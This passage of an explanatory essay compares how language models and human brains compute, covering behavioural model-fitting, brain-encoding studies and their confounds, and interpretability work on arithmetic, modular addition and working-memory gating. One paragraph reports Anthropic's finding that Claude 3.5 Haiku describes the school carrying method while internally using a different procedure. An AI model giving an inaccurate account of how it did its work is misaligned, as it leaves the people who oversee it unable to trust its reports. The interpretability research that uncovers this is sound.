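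The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. Suppose only the best expert likes product X, and only the two weakest like product Y. Counting ratings, Y wins 2 to 1. Weighting the experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, X wins 1 to 0.375. If weighting has 70 per cent of the influence and counting has 30 per cent, X wins with 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1, against 0.7 × 0.375 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.86 for Y. On a measure of misfit, where lower is better, the strict rule had scored 181.7. The new rule scored 71.7, and Centaur scored 72.5.

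This is a good use of a model that nobody understands. It also shows that a good fit tells us little about the steps that produced the choices, because a one-line rule and a network with 70 billion weights fit the same choices equally well.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Any finite set of answers could come from many different procedures, including looking them up in a list. Collecting more answers helps tell these procedures apart only if they would give different answers to some of the new questions. In practice, researchers compare a limited number of candidates and pick the one that fits best. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) measured how often the best-fitting candidate is the one that produced the answers.

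Avitan and Golan used twenty artificial vision networks and 4.5 million human judgements of which of three photographs was the odd one out. A network's internal states give a similarity score for each pair of photographs, and the higher a pair's score, the more likely the network is to choose the third photograph. For photographs a, b and c, the probability of choosing a is exp(S_bc) divided by exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc), where S_bc is the similarity of b and c. If a dog and a wolf score 3 and each scores 1 with a hammer, the network picks the hammer 79 per cent of the time. Avitan and Golan fitted a linear map for each network that adjusted its similarities to match human judgements as closely as possible. They also added a scaling factor to make its answers as variable as people's.

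Then they let each network take the place of the human participants. It generated artificial answers, and they fitted all twenty networks to those answers from scratch, including the one that had produced them. If the usual method works, that network should fit best. It did so less than 20 per cent of the time with a few thousand judgements, and less than half the time with 100,000, a typical size for a small experiment. Even with 4.2 million judgements, it fitted best less than 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time, so the answers carried a lot of information about which network had produced them, but not enough to identify it reliably.

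The errors were systematic. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, often fit best when another had generated the data. The networks most often misidentified from their own data were those that the map had changed the most, which suggests that the map was hiding real differences between them. Tighter limits on the map made the right network easier to identify but its predictions less accurate. Sutter and colleagues found the same difficulty with flexible maps inside networks.

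Avitan and Golan's exact percentages apply only to their task and their twenty networks. When they added ten more networks, the success rate levelled off near 70 per cent. The problem is harder in real studies, because the data come from a human brain and none of the candidates is a brain. On the real human judgements, several networks came close to the best possible score and none was significantly ahead.

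### Errors, timing and unusual inputs

Researchers can learn more from behaviour by choosing cases where the candidate procedures give different answers. Avitan and Golan recommend testing the networks on images chosen to make their answers differ, and on images unlike those used for fitting.

Errors often reveal more about a person's method than correct answers do. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in columns and forgets to carry gets 85, and someone who rounds 59 up to 60 and forgets to subtract the 1 gets 96.

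Limits are informative for the same reason. Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur lacks the most basic constraints of human cognition. In their test of short-term memory, it recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, according to a *Science* article quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). This is probably because a transformer can look back at all the text in its input, which amounts to an enormous working memory. A system with that much memory doesn't need the shortcuts people use to cope with a small one.

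Timing is harder to compare. If carrying is an extra step, a person who adds in columns should be slower on 36 + 59 than on 36 + 53. Centaur can produce a response time in milliseconds, but, as Orr and colleagues point out, this is predicted text and does not measure how long any process took. Binz and colleagues used an indirect method based on Hick's law, which relates response times to uncertainty. They used the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions to predict how long people had taken over nearly four million choices. Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in response times, against 77 per cent for the specialised models. This suggests that Centaur and people are uncertain about the same choices, but it reveals little about the steps that make people slow.

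*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of behavioural patterns. Two of its four authors, Milena Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, also worked on Centaur. The researchers gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to three leading AI models of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 13 of the tasks, the scores of people and machines were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers then trained a program to tell people from machines, using either the scores or features such as the order of clicks, the kinds of error, and whether a player changed strategy after a loss. On the 13 matched tasks, the program ranked a random person as more human than a random machine 55 per cent of the time on average when it used scores, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, and 88 per cent when it used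 the other features.

Some of that gap may come from the set-up, because the AI models worked from screenshots while people watched a live screen. The features are also just a more detailed record of behaviour, so they can rule out a shared procedure more easily than they can establish one.

Centaur behaved more like people than the three general models did on the three tasks that Rmus and colleagues could put into text. Its average distance from people was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 for Gemini, 1.36 for GPT-5 and 1.65 for Claude. The program classified 44 per cent of Centaur's runs as human, and at most 20 per cent of the runs from any general model.

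A human-like pattern of errors is better evidence of a shared procedure when it appears on a new task, in a model that was not trained to reproduce it. Rmus and colleagues trained other models directly on the human patterns for a task, and the models' distance from those patterns fell to 0.22. On tasks without this training, the distance was 0.66, slightly worse than for models trained only to copy individual choices.

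## What it shows when an AI's internal states predict brain activity

Researchers can rarely tell from a system's answers alone which procedure produced them, so many compare the internal activity of brains and language models. They record people's brain activity while they follow a story, run a language model on the same words, and check how well the model's internal states predict the recordings. This measure, called brain predictivity, is often high. Some neuroscientists take this as a sign that brains and language models process language in similar ways, while others suspect that much of the predictivity has little to do with language.

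### How an encoding model works

An encoding model is the statistical link between the two sets of data. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, worked with nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons. Such electrodes follow the activity of a small patch of cortex far more closely in time than a typical fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow and takes an image every couple of seconds. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words, and the researchers gave the same text to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model with 48 layers. They then went through these steps:

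1. Take the list of numbers (the vector) that one layer of the model produces for each word, and compress it to 50 numbers.
2. Choose an electrode and a delay, such as 200 milliseconds after a word begins, and note the strength of the signal at that delay for every word.
3. Using nine-tenths of the words, find the weights that bring a weighted sum of the 50 numbers as close as possible to the signal: signal ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀ + b.
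4. Use those weights to predict the signal for the remaining tenth, and rotate until every word has had its turn.
5. Correlate the predicted signal with the real one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

Goldstein and colleagues ran a separate fit for every layer at each of 161 delays, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after, for a total of 7,728 fits per electrode.

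Researchers score the map on unseen words so that it can't do well just by memorising its data. They also restrict it to a weighted sum, which can do little more than pick out information that the layer already holds in a simple form. A more complex map could compute that information itself, a problem that also arises in tests for algorithms inside networks.

### Deeper layers match later activity

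Earlier studies had found that a model's middle layers predict brain activity best, and in this study layer 22 did best in the inferior frontal gyrus, the region that contains Broca's area. The new finding was that, in this region, the early layers predicted the signal best around the moment a word began, and deeper layers predicted it best progressively later. The correlation between a layer's number and the delay at which it predicted best was 0.85.

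The same correlation was 0.92 in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 in the temporal pole, where the best delay moved from about 100 milliseconds before the word began for layer 1 to about 400 milliseconds after it began for layer 48. The layers showed no clear order in the middle superior temporal gyrus, which lies near the area that first processes sound. These correlations measure how neatly the layers line up in time, not how accurately any layer predicts the signal.

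The order in which intermediate results appear is part of an algorithm, so this finding is better evidence of a shared procedure than a high prediction score would be. Goldstein and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that early layers mostly represent the previous word, late layers the current word, and the layers between them a blend of the two. They made 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers, and the real layers matched the timing of brain activity significantly better. The order also appeared for words GPT-2 XL had failed to predict, and with the newer model Llama 2.

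Still, the 48 layers are weaker evidence than 48 independent measurements would be. Each layer of a transformer adds to what the previous one passed on, so neighbouring layers hold similar numbers and tend to peak at similar times. A slow drift of the peak times in the right direction is therefore enough to produce a high correlation. Finding the drift in three regions makes chance a less likely explanation, but all the data come from one podcast and a handful of patients, and the temporal pole had only six electrodes.

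Goldstein and colleagues compared the LLM with features from traditional linguistics: each word's speech sounds, its meaningful parts, its grammatical role and its meaning. These features predicted the signal less well, and the delays at which they predicted it best showed no significant order. This was a weak test of the rival theory. With four levels instead of 48, even an orderly sequence could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The grammar features were also just labels for a word and a few related words in the sentence, and left out the operations by which a linguistic theory builds a sentence. Goldstein and colleagues say that other versions might do better than the LLM, and they released their data so that others can test this.

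Goldstein and colleagues also note that a transformer can process many words at once, passing them up through its layers, whereas a brain region takes words one at a time and seems to go through the corresponding stages over several hundred milliseconds. They suggest that a recurrent network, which reuses the same units from one moment to the next, might resemble the cortex more closely.

### A baseline that knows nothing about language

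An encoding model can score well for reasons that have nothing to do with words. The best-known example concerns a 2021 paper in which Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL did best, and on one set it accounted for all the variation that any model could be expected to explain. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better, and even transformers with random weights did surprisingly well. The researchers concluded that AI designs were converging on ones that capture key aspects of how the brain processes language.

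*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same recordings and found that Schrimpf and colleagues had shuffled the data so that sentences from one passage could end up in both the training and the test set. This is a flaw because brain signals change slowly, so two moments close together look alike whatever the person is reading. Suppose that someone reads a passage of four sentences and the signal is 5, 6, 6 and 5. If the researcher holds out only the second sentence, they can guess a value of about 5.5 from its neighbours, which is close to the true 6, without knowing anything about the text.

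Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that exploits only this flaw. It gives similar numbers to nearby sentences in a passage and unrelated numbers to sentences from different passages. With shuffled data, the baseline predicted brain activity at least as well as GPT-2 XL on all three sets of recordings. It also accounted for more than 80 per cent of what GPT-2 XL explained in the first set, more than 50 per cent in the second, and nearly all of it in the third.

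When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, the baseline's score necessarily fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed significantly above the baseline's. On two of the three sets, the layers that had scored best now tended to score worst, and GPT-type models no longer consistently beat other designs. Models that take context into account still did better on all three sets than static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence.

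*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) traced the success of random networks to something even simpler, the length of each sentence and its position in the passage. The first layer of an untrained GPT-2 XL applies a fixed function that turns numbers averaging zero into numbers with a positive average, so adding up the vectors of all the words in a sentence gives a larger total for a longer sentence. GPT-2 also adds a particular vector for each position in the text, so the vectors also carry information about where the sentence appears. Once the regression included length and position, adding the untrained network did not improve the prediction for any location in the brain after statistical correction. Its success is therefore not evidence that the transformer design resembles the brain.

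For the trained model, length, position and static word vectors explained most of the score. Representations of each word's sense in context and of sentence structure added a little. Carina Kauf and colleagues had similarly argued in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024) that word meanings matter more than grammar for the match between language models and the brain.

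Samuel Nastase, who co-authored the podcast study, reviewed an early version of the reanalysis in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025). Nastase agreed that shuffling was a serious mistake but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field because of it. Many groups already held out continuous stretches of data, including, according to Nastase, the group behind the podcast study. Nastase also noted that the three disputed datasets are small, with ten, five and five participants, and that two of them use short and rather artificial texts. The link between how well a model predicts words and how well it predicts brain activity, which vanished in the reanalysis, had appeared in much larger samples, one of 100 people scanned with fMRI and one of 95 people whose brains' magnetic fields were recorded.

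The preprint that Nastase reviewed, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, attributed the interesting connections found in the three datasets largely to fragile methods. The published version says only that some of the apparent similarity arose this way, and that many studies avoid the problem.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) directly tested whether the match needs language, using three control transformers trained on protein folding instead of text. It found that the correlation with brain activity was specific to models trained on human language. The correlation also depended on whether the models kept track of word position, which we would expect if the brain uses word order, but also if position is a confound.

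### Whether the brain predicts the next word

If the brain constantly predicted the next word, as an LLM does, the two would share at least part of their function. The strongest claim that it does came from an earlier paper by Goldstein's group, *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022). A word's vector predicted the brain's activity up to two seconds before the patient heard the word, and did so better when the word was easy to guess. The group took this as a sign that the brain had already activated the word.

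*Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. When a listener hears "Sherlock Holmes", the vector for "Holmes" indicates that the previous word was probably "Sherlock", because the two words usually occur together. A regression can therefore use that vector to predict the brain's response to "Sherlock", which includes activity from before "Holmes" began, even if the listener anticipated nothing.

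To test this, Schönmann and colleagues replaced the brain recording with the sound of the speech itself. The word vectors still "predicted" the sound before a word began, and did so better for predictable words, even though a sound recording cannot anticipate anything. Both effects also appeared in the material from the 2022 study. Two proposed corrections, removing repeated word pairs and subtracting whatever the previous word explained, did not eliminate them.

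Schönmann and colleagues accept that people predict language, since reading times and later brain responses both depend on how predictable a word is. They argue that brain activity before a word cannot show whether the brain or the regression did the predicting. This also affects how to interpret the 2025 podcast study's finding that early layers peaked before the word. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that these peaks may be left over from previous words. Schönmann and colleagues did not test the order of the layers, so the order needs a separate check against the sound.

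Even where people do predict, they may not do it as an LLM does. In a 2026 study in *Nature Neuroscience*, Nai Ding and colleagues reported that the brain predicts less at the boundaries between phrases. In "the old man by the river sold his boat", one such boundary falls between "river" and "sold". According to the Ernst Strüngmann Institute (ESI, 2026), which took part in the study, the hypothesis was that the brain balances good predictions against limited working memory. The researchers expected predictions to be more accurate within a phrase than across a boundary, and their experiments on brain activity and behaviour supported this. Zou, Poeppel and Ding (2025) had presented what appears to be the same work at a conference, with three experiments using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head.

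Ding's explanation, in IBM Think's *Why the human brain may hold the key to cheaper, smarter AI*, is that the brain compresses a finished phrase into a single item, which takes effort, so it puts less into guessing the next word. Training gives an LLM no such reason to put less into prediction, because the loss penalises a bad guess in the same way wherever it falls. A transformer also has a much larger working memory, so it has less need to compress. It may still build summaries of phrases, but its design doesn't require it to.

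The rhetoric scholar Randy Harris offered IBM Think a less dramatic explanation, suggesting that people are simply more open about what comes next once a phrase has ended. This is a reasonable objection, since the first word of a phrase is harder for any system to guess. The difference from LLMs is interesting only if the brain predicts words at phrase boundaries less accurately than the preceding words would allow, as Ding claims.

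### Using other brains as the standard

A score of 0.3 or 0.6 means little without something to compare it to. One possible comparison is how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for vision in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, using fMRI scans of ten people who watched more than a thousand three-second video clips. They tested 47 image and video models.

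By the usual linear measure, the best models predicted activity in a region of one person's visual cortex as well as another person's brain did, and sometimes better. But these models had little in common. V-JEPA 2, which learned by predicting missing parts of videos, scored highest, followed closely by models that had learned to match pictures with text or to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions. For most regions, several models scored too close to the best one to be distinguished from it. Avitan and Golan had the same difficulty identifying vision networks from the networks' answers.

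Höfling and colleagues therefore added a second requirement. A region of the brain resembles some regions more than others, and a good model of it should show the same pattern of resemblance. Suppose one person's primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, predicts another person's V1 with a score of 1.0, a neighbouring region with 0.8 and a distant region with 0.3. Model A scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.15 on these regions, and model B scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.55. Both models predict V1 equally well, but the correlation between their scores and the brain's across the three regions is 1 for A and −0.96 for B.

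The patterns in real brains were very similar from person to person, and no model reproduced them as well as another brain did. V-JEPA models, which led on the ordinary score, did badly on most regions. For instance, by the linear measure they predicted V1 and higher visual regions about equally well, although these regions respond to increasingly complex features from one stage to the next. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a model may predict the brain well without being a good model of how it works.

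*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applies the same idea, along with several others, to language in a test called L-PACT. To pass, a model must predict brain activity better than a range of controls, reproduce the pattern across recording sites, lose predictive power in a specific way when the researcher removes a particular kind of information, and come reasonably close to matching brain recordings as well as they match each other. The controls are strict. One shifts the model's vectors along the story so that they line up with the wrong words, and another uses random numbers that change as slowly as the real vectors.

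In May 2026 Jia reported that none of the language models tested passed any of the tests. Controls explained the results of all 146 final comparisons. In the first test, 196 of 414 comparisons beat a simple baseline of word timing and similar features, but in each case some control did at least as well.

This result is weaker evidence against a match than it sounds. To check that the method could detect a real match, Jia put one brain recording in the model's place and tested whether it matched another. The method found a match in all nine summaries for a dataset called Brain Treebank, but in none of the nine for the podcast recordings, which appear to be the ones Goldstein and colleagues used. One reason may be that doctors placed each patient's electrodes according to medical need, so the sites differ between people. If one brain fails to match another, we can learn very little from a language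 model's failure on the same recordings. Most of the comparisons, 134 of 146, came from a third dataset, for which Jia reports only simpler checks. The models were also small and did not include GPT-2 XL.

The method is also deliberately strict. It compares a model with whichever control did best, and the best of eight noisy scores will often be too high by luck. Jia acknowledges that the controls may capture some genuine language processing.

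A month later, Jia (2026) reported a larger analysis of eight models in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*. This time the models predicted brain activity better than the controls in 67 of 432 comparisons (about 16 per cent) on Brain Treebank and the podcast data, though the advantage was patchy when averaged by participant. Tests for a shared pattern across recording sites, and for dependence on specific kinds of linguistic information, still found nothing beyond the controls. These results contradict the earlier claim that language models predict nothing special about these recordings, but Jia found no evidence of anything deeper than prediction.

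### Training a model to predict the brain badly

All of these studies measure how well two systems match. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, changed how well they match to see what would happen. They further trained three small language models, versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama, on text that people had read in an fMRI scanner, either a chapter of a Harry Potter book or stories from a radio programme.

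Merlin and Toneva trained the model to keep predicting the text as well as before while making its internal states less useful for predicting the reader's brain activity. They attached an extra output that learned to predict that activity as well as it could, and they reversed its training signal as it passed back into the model, so that the model learned to make the prediction as inaccurate as possible. Control models went through the same procedure with the brain scans in scrambled order, so that they had nothing systematic to remove.

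Merlin and Toneva called the resulting models brain-misaligned and compared them with the controls on more than 200 language tasks. The brain-misaligned models did significantly worse overall, most clearly on grammar and meaning, although no single area of language showed a significant loss in every combination of model and text. The effect was weaker with GPT-2. It just missed significance for Harry Potter (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent for the radio stories. A third group, which had learned to predict the brain better, beat the controls in every setting. But the original models, without this extra training, still did better in some settings.

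Merlin and Toneva's experiment shows that language models use much of the information that predicts brain activity, which correlations alone cannot show. They conclude that similarity to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence, but the experiment doesn't show that the models use the information as the brain does. Brain responses to a story depend on what the words mean, so a model that learns to hide everything related to those responses will lose some information about meaning, which any system would need for the tasks. The control with scrambled scans doesn't rule this out, because it removes no information about the text. A stricter control would hide an equal amount of linguistic information unrelated to brain activity.

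The comparisons also included only models that had not become measurably worse at predicting the text. So, at least on those texts, a network can do the job it was trained for about equally well with internal states that look much less like the brain's.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which offers a general explanation of why a brain and a network that has only read text might have similar internal states. They argued that as networks become more capable, their representations converge, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and sentences are like those shadows, and on this hypothesis a network that models either well enough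 will end up representing the world that produced them.

Two networks converge when the things one represents as similar are also represented as similar by the other. If a vision model gives similar vectors to photographs of a dog and a wolf, a language model should give similar vectors to their captions. Part of the argument for convergence is that there are far fewer ways to do many hard tasks than to do one easy task. If that also applies to brains, which deal with the same world, they should be converging on the same representation.

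Later evidence on the hypothesis is mixed. In its favour, *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025) reported that LLM vectors for photograph captions match activity in the brain's visual regions when people look at the photographs. Whole captions matched better than the average of their separate words, so the relations between the words mattered. The match is striking for a model trained on text, but captions describe what people notice in a picture, which may explain some of it.

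As evidence against convergence, Höfling and colleagues cite 2025 work by Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre, who found that better vision models are no longer better models of the brain, though for years the two had improved together. Höfling and colleagues suggest that strong regularities in natural scenes lead brains and networks to share a general-purpose set of features, which they then use in different ways to solve particular tasks. Their own results also show that a coarse measure can create an impression of convergence, because models that looked equally close to the brain on the ordinary score differed sharply once the pattern across regions was also counted.

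The hypothesis is also only about representations. Even if representations converged completely, two systems could still use different steps, as GPT-2 and Pythia models appear to do when they name the receiver in a sentence.

### From similar states to similar steps

A person who adds 36 and 59 in columns briefly holds "5, carry 1" on the way to the answer, while a person who rounds 59 up to 60 briefly holds 96. If researchers recorded both people over a thousand different sums, an encoding model could predict one person's activity from the other's quite well despite their different methods, because both people's activity depends on the numbers they started with and the answer they reached. The methods differ in a brief intermediate state, which might change the model's score by very little.

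*Linguistics and human brain* (2026) raises the same concern about grammar. Simple statistics of the words in a sentence might predict brain activity while a person works out the sentence's structure, even if the model never works out that structure.

High brain predictivity is therefore evidence that two systems hold related information, provided that the researchers held out continuous stretches of data for testing and ruled out word rate, position and the regularities of language as explanations. In careful studies, some of the match survives these checks. High predictivity is weak evidence that the systems share an algorithm, since different procedures for the same task often need much of the same information. A low score is not decisive either, because the recordings are noisy and, as the podcast data showed, even two brains can fail to match.

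The order of processing that Goldstein and colleagues found goes a step further by giving evidence about which results come first. The phrase-boundary study instead suggests a difference, with the brain compressing its input where a transformer can keep every word. Neither study identifies the operations that turn one state into the next. Researchers can use causal abstraction to test a guess about those operations in a network, but not yet with the same precision in a listener's brain. The best tasks for comparison are therefore small, well-understood ones in which researchers have some independent idea of the brain's steps.

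## Comparing the steps inside: arithmetic, memory and navigation

For a few small tasks, researchers know enough about a network's steps to compare them with what psychologists and neuroscientists have learned about people or animals. The steps may match because the task leaves so little choice that any system that masters it ends up working the same way, just as sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies because both have to move fast through water. They may also match because the two systems are built or learn in similar ways, in which case they should match on other tasks too. A match is better evidence of such a similarity when the task has several good solutions and both systems use the same one.

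### Adding 36 and 59

The review *Looking into the Calculating Mind* describes experiments that tracked people's eyes while they did sums. When people checked sums such as 18 + 27, they looked longer at the units digits if the sum needed a carry. The researchers inferred that people add the units exactly, instead of estimating, to find out whether they have to carry. In another experiment, adults could start a three-digit sum with either the units or the hundreds. They used both methods, and started with the units more often when there were more carries.

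Carrying is also more than a yes-or-no step. Klein, Willmes and colleagues (2010), in *Categorical and continuous*, gave 17 volunteers 96 sums in an fMRI scanner. The volunteers slowed down steadily as the total of the units digits rose, whether or not there was a carry, so 17 + 39 is harder than 24 + 37 even though both need a carry. Once the researchers allowed for the units total, the need for a carry explained no significant further difference in speed. The two factors are hard to separate because they are closely related, but the scans suggested that both matter. Activity linked to the carry itself appeared in language areas and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Activity that grew with the units total appeared in a part of the parietal cortex that deals with quantities.

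Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, seems to do such sums without carrying. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the model's "features", which are patterns of internal activity that stand for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. For 36 + 59, two sets of features work in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "a sum near 92". The other works out the last digit exactly, from the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

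Anthropic tested the last-digit path by changing one of its features. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active when the model completes some academic references. For example, the year for volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

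According to Anthropic, the model describes the school method instead because it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to do sums through a separate process, so its explanations need not match the method it uses.

People and the model have both memorized that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but any exact method needs that fact. Where the task allows different methods, people typically use the units to adjust the tens, while the model uses a rough estimate of the whole sum.

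This is one older model, but studies of other models have found similar combinations of partial clues. *Close enough?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which some parts of an LLM approximated the size of the answer while others did arithmetic with remainders. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons respond, for example, to a result within a certain range or a particular digit pattern.

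LLMs also have the difficulty of writing the answer from left to right when carries move from right to left. People with pencil and paper avoid this by starting with the units. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) tested three LLMs and concluded that they look only one column ahead. To write the first digit of 248 + 351, such a model would check the tens, which add up to 9. But the hundreds digit also depends on whether the units carry a 1, which would make the 9 a 10. They don't here (the answer is 599), but they do in 248 + 354, which is 602.

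Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a different explanation of the same kind of mistake. They gave Qwen3-4B, an open model, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and concluded that it represents the carry as a continuous quantity. For a given column, this quantity is the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the one after that divided by 100, and so on. The true carry is the whole-number part. For the hundreds column of 248 + 351, the quantity is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, so the carry is 0. For 248 + 354, it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. A little noise in the network can push 0.99 above 1 and give 699 instead of 599. This explains why LLMs' errors in long sums are so often off by one, and Wen and colleagues found that errors clustered near the whole numbers at which the carry changes.

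A continuous carry and the gradual slowing that Klein and colleagues saw in people lead to opposite predictions, although they sound alike. The carry quantity is 1.1 in 24 + 37, close to the threshold, and 1.6 in 17 + 39. If this account of the model holds for such short sums, which Wen and colleagues did not test, the model should be more likely to make a mistake on 24 + 37, which people find easier.

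*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports the strictest test of carrying so far, using successive training stages of the open model Olmo-3. Simple decoders could read the carries from the model's internal states, as *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) had found in another model. Dalton then tried to change a carry inside the network, using a learned swap much like the rotation search described earlier. On 64 pairs of sums, the model gave the answer that the new carry implied in 1.6 per cent of cases at an early stage of post-training and 12.5 per cent at the end. Copying the states directly from one sum to the other never produced that answer. These results don't prove that the model never carries, because the carry may be spread across the network or stored non-linearly. But the model fails this test for using the school method,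 and Dalton regards Anthropic's evidence for an algorithm as suggestive, not definitive.

The result was different when the model wrote out its working. Late in training, blocking its access to written statements about carries changed its subsequent predictions more than blocking random passages did. The school method may therefore describe what the model does when it writes out its working better than what it does when it answers immediately.

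### The clock and the pizza

Finding the last digit of a sum is an example of modular addition, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. Researchers have studied it closely in tiny transformers that do nothing else. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure one such network had learned. Soon afterwards, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that a very similar network used a different procedure.

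On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Both procedures start by placing each number on a circle, with 10 at 300 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees.

The clock procedure adds the angles. The total is 390 degrees, which is 30 after a full turn, and 1 is at 30 degrees.

The pizza procedure instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle at 15 degrees. The halfway point of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. All pairs with the same answer have halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, or the pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the point.

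Unlike the clock, the pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because the halfway point is then the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. If a and b are the two numbers and w is the angle of one step, the clock gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The pizza multiplies that score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3 and zero for opposite numbers. Networks avoid the problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. In the network that Zhong and colleagues studied, which worked with 59 numbers, one circle alone gave 32.8 per cent accuracy and three gave 91.4 per cent.

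The two networks differed only in their attention. The clock algorithm must multiply one input by the other, which attention can do. The network with fixed attention used the pizza algorithm, which needs only an absolute value. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in design can lead networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms from the same training data.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argued that both procedures are versions of one more abstract method, in which each group of units narrows the answer to a set of candidates and only the right answer is in all the sets. They model this on the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder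 10 when divided by 13.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained hundreds of networks and found that both designs arrange the possible inputs in almost the same shape, the disc of the pizza. The network that Zhong and colleagues had published as their example of a clock also arranges them this way. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. However, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the mechanism of such a network as a clock, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized LLMs do ordinary addition by a version of the clock.

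Researchers who could inspect every weight disagreed for more than two years about whether two nearly identical networks ran the same procedure. Much of the disagreement was about how finely to describe the steps, as with the two versions of Euclid's algorithm. Numbers that wrap round fit naturally on a circle, so the task probably leads networks to use one. A person working out when a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end is more likely to count on from 10, or subtract 12 from 13, than to use a circle.

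### Keeping things in mind

Working memory is the small store that lets you keep a phone number in mind while you dial it. Michael Frank, a neuroscientist now at Brown University, helped develop a theory in 2006 in which groups of cells in the prefrontal cortex act as separate addresses. In this theory, the basal ganglia and the thalamus, which lie deep in the brain, act as gates. An input gate controls whether something new enters memory and at which address, and an output gate controls which stored item is used next.

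In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) trained a very small transformer on a task that psychologists had designed to need such gates. Suppose box A holds a 4 and box B holds a 3. The network receives "store, A, 5" and must output whether 5 matches the number in A. The numbers differ, and A now holds 5. Next it receives "ignore, B, 4". The numbers differ again, but B keeps its 3.

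In a transformer, each token has a key, which works like a label, and a query, which works like a search term. Attention draws information from the tokens whose keys fit the query. In the trained network, the keys worked as input gates. Items marked "store" received 86.8 per cent of the attention in the second layer, and items marked "ignore" received 0.4 per cent. The queries worked as output gates, picking out the right box. Traylor and colleagues confirmed this by swapping internal states. When they changed only the keys, as if the item had been marked "ignore" instead of "store", attention moved away from it in every case.

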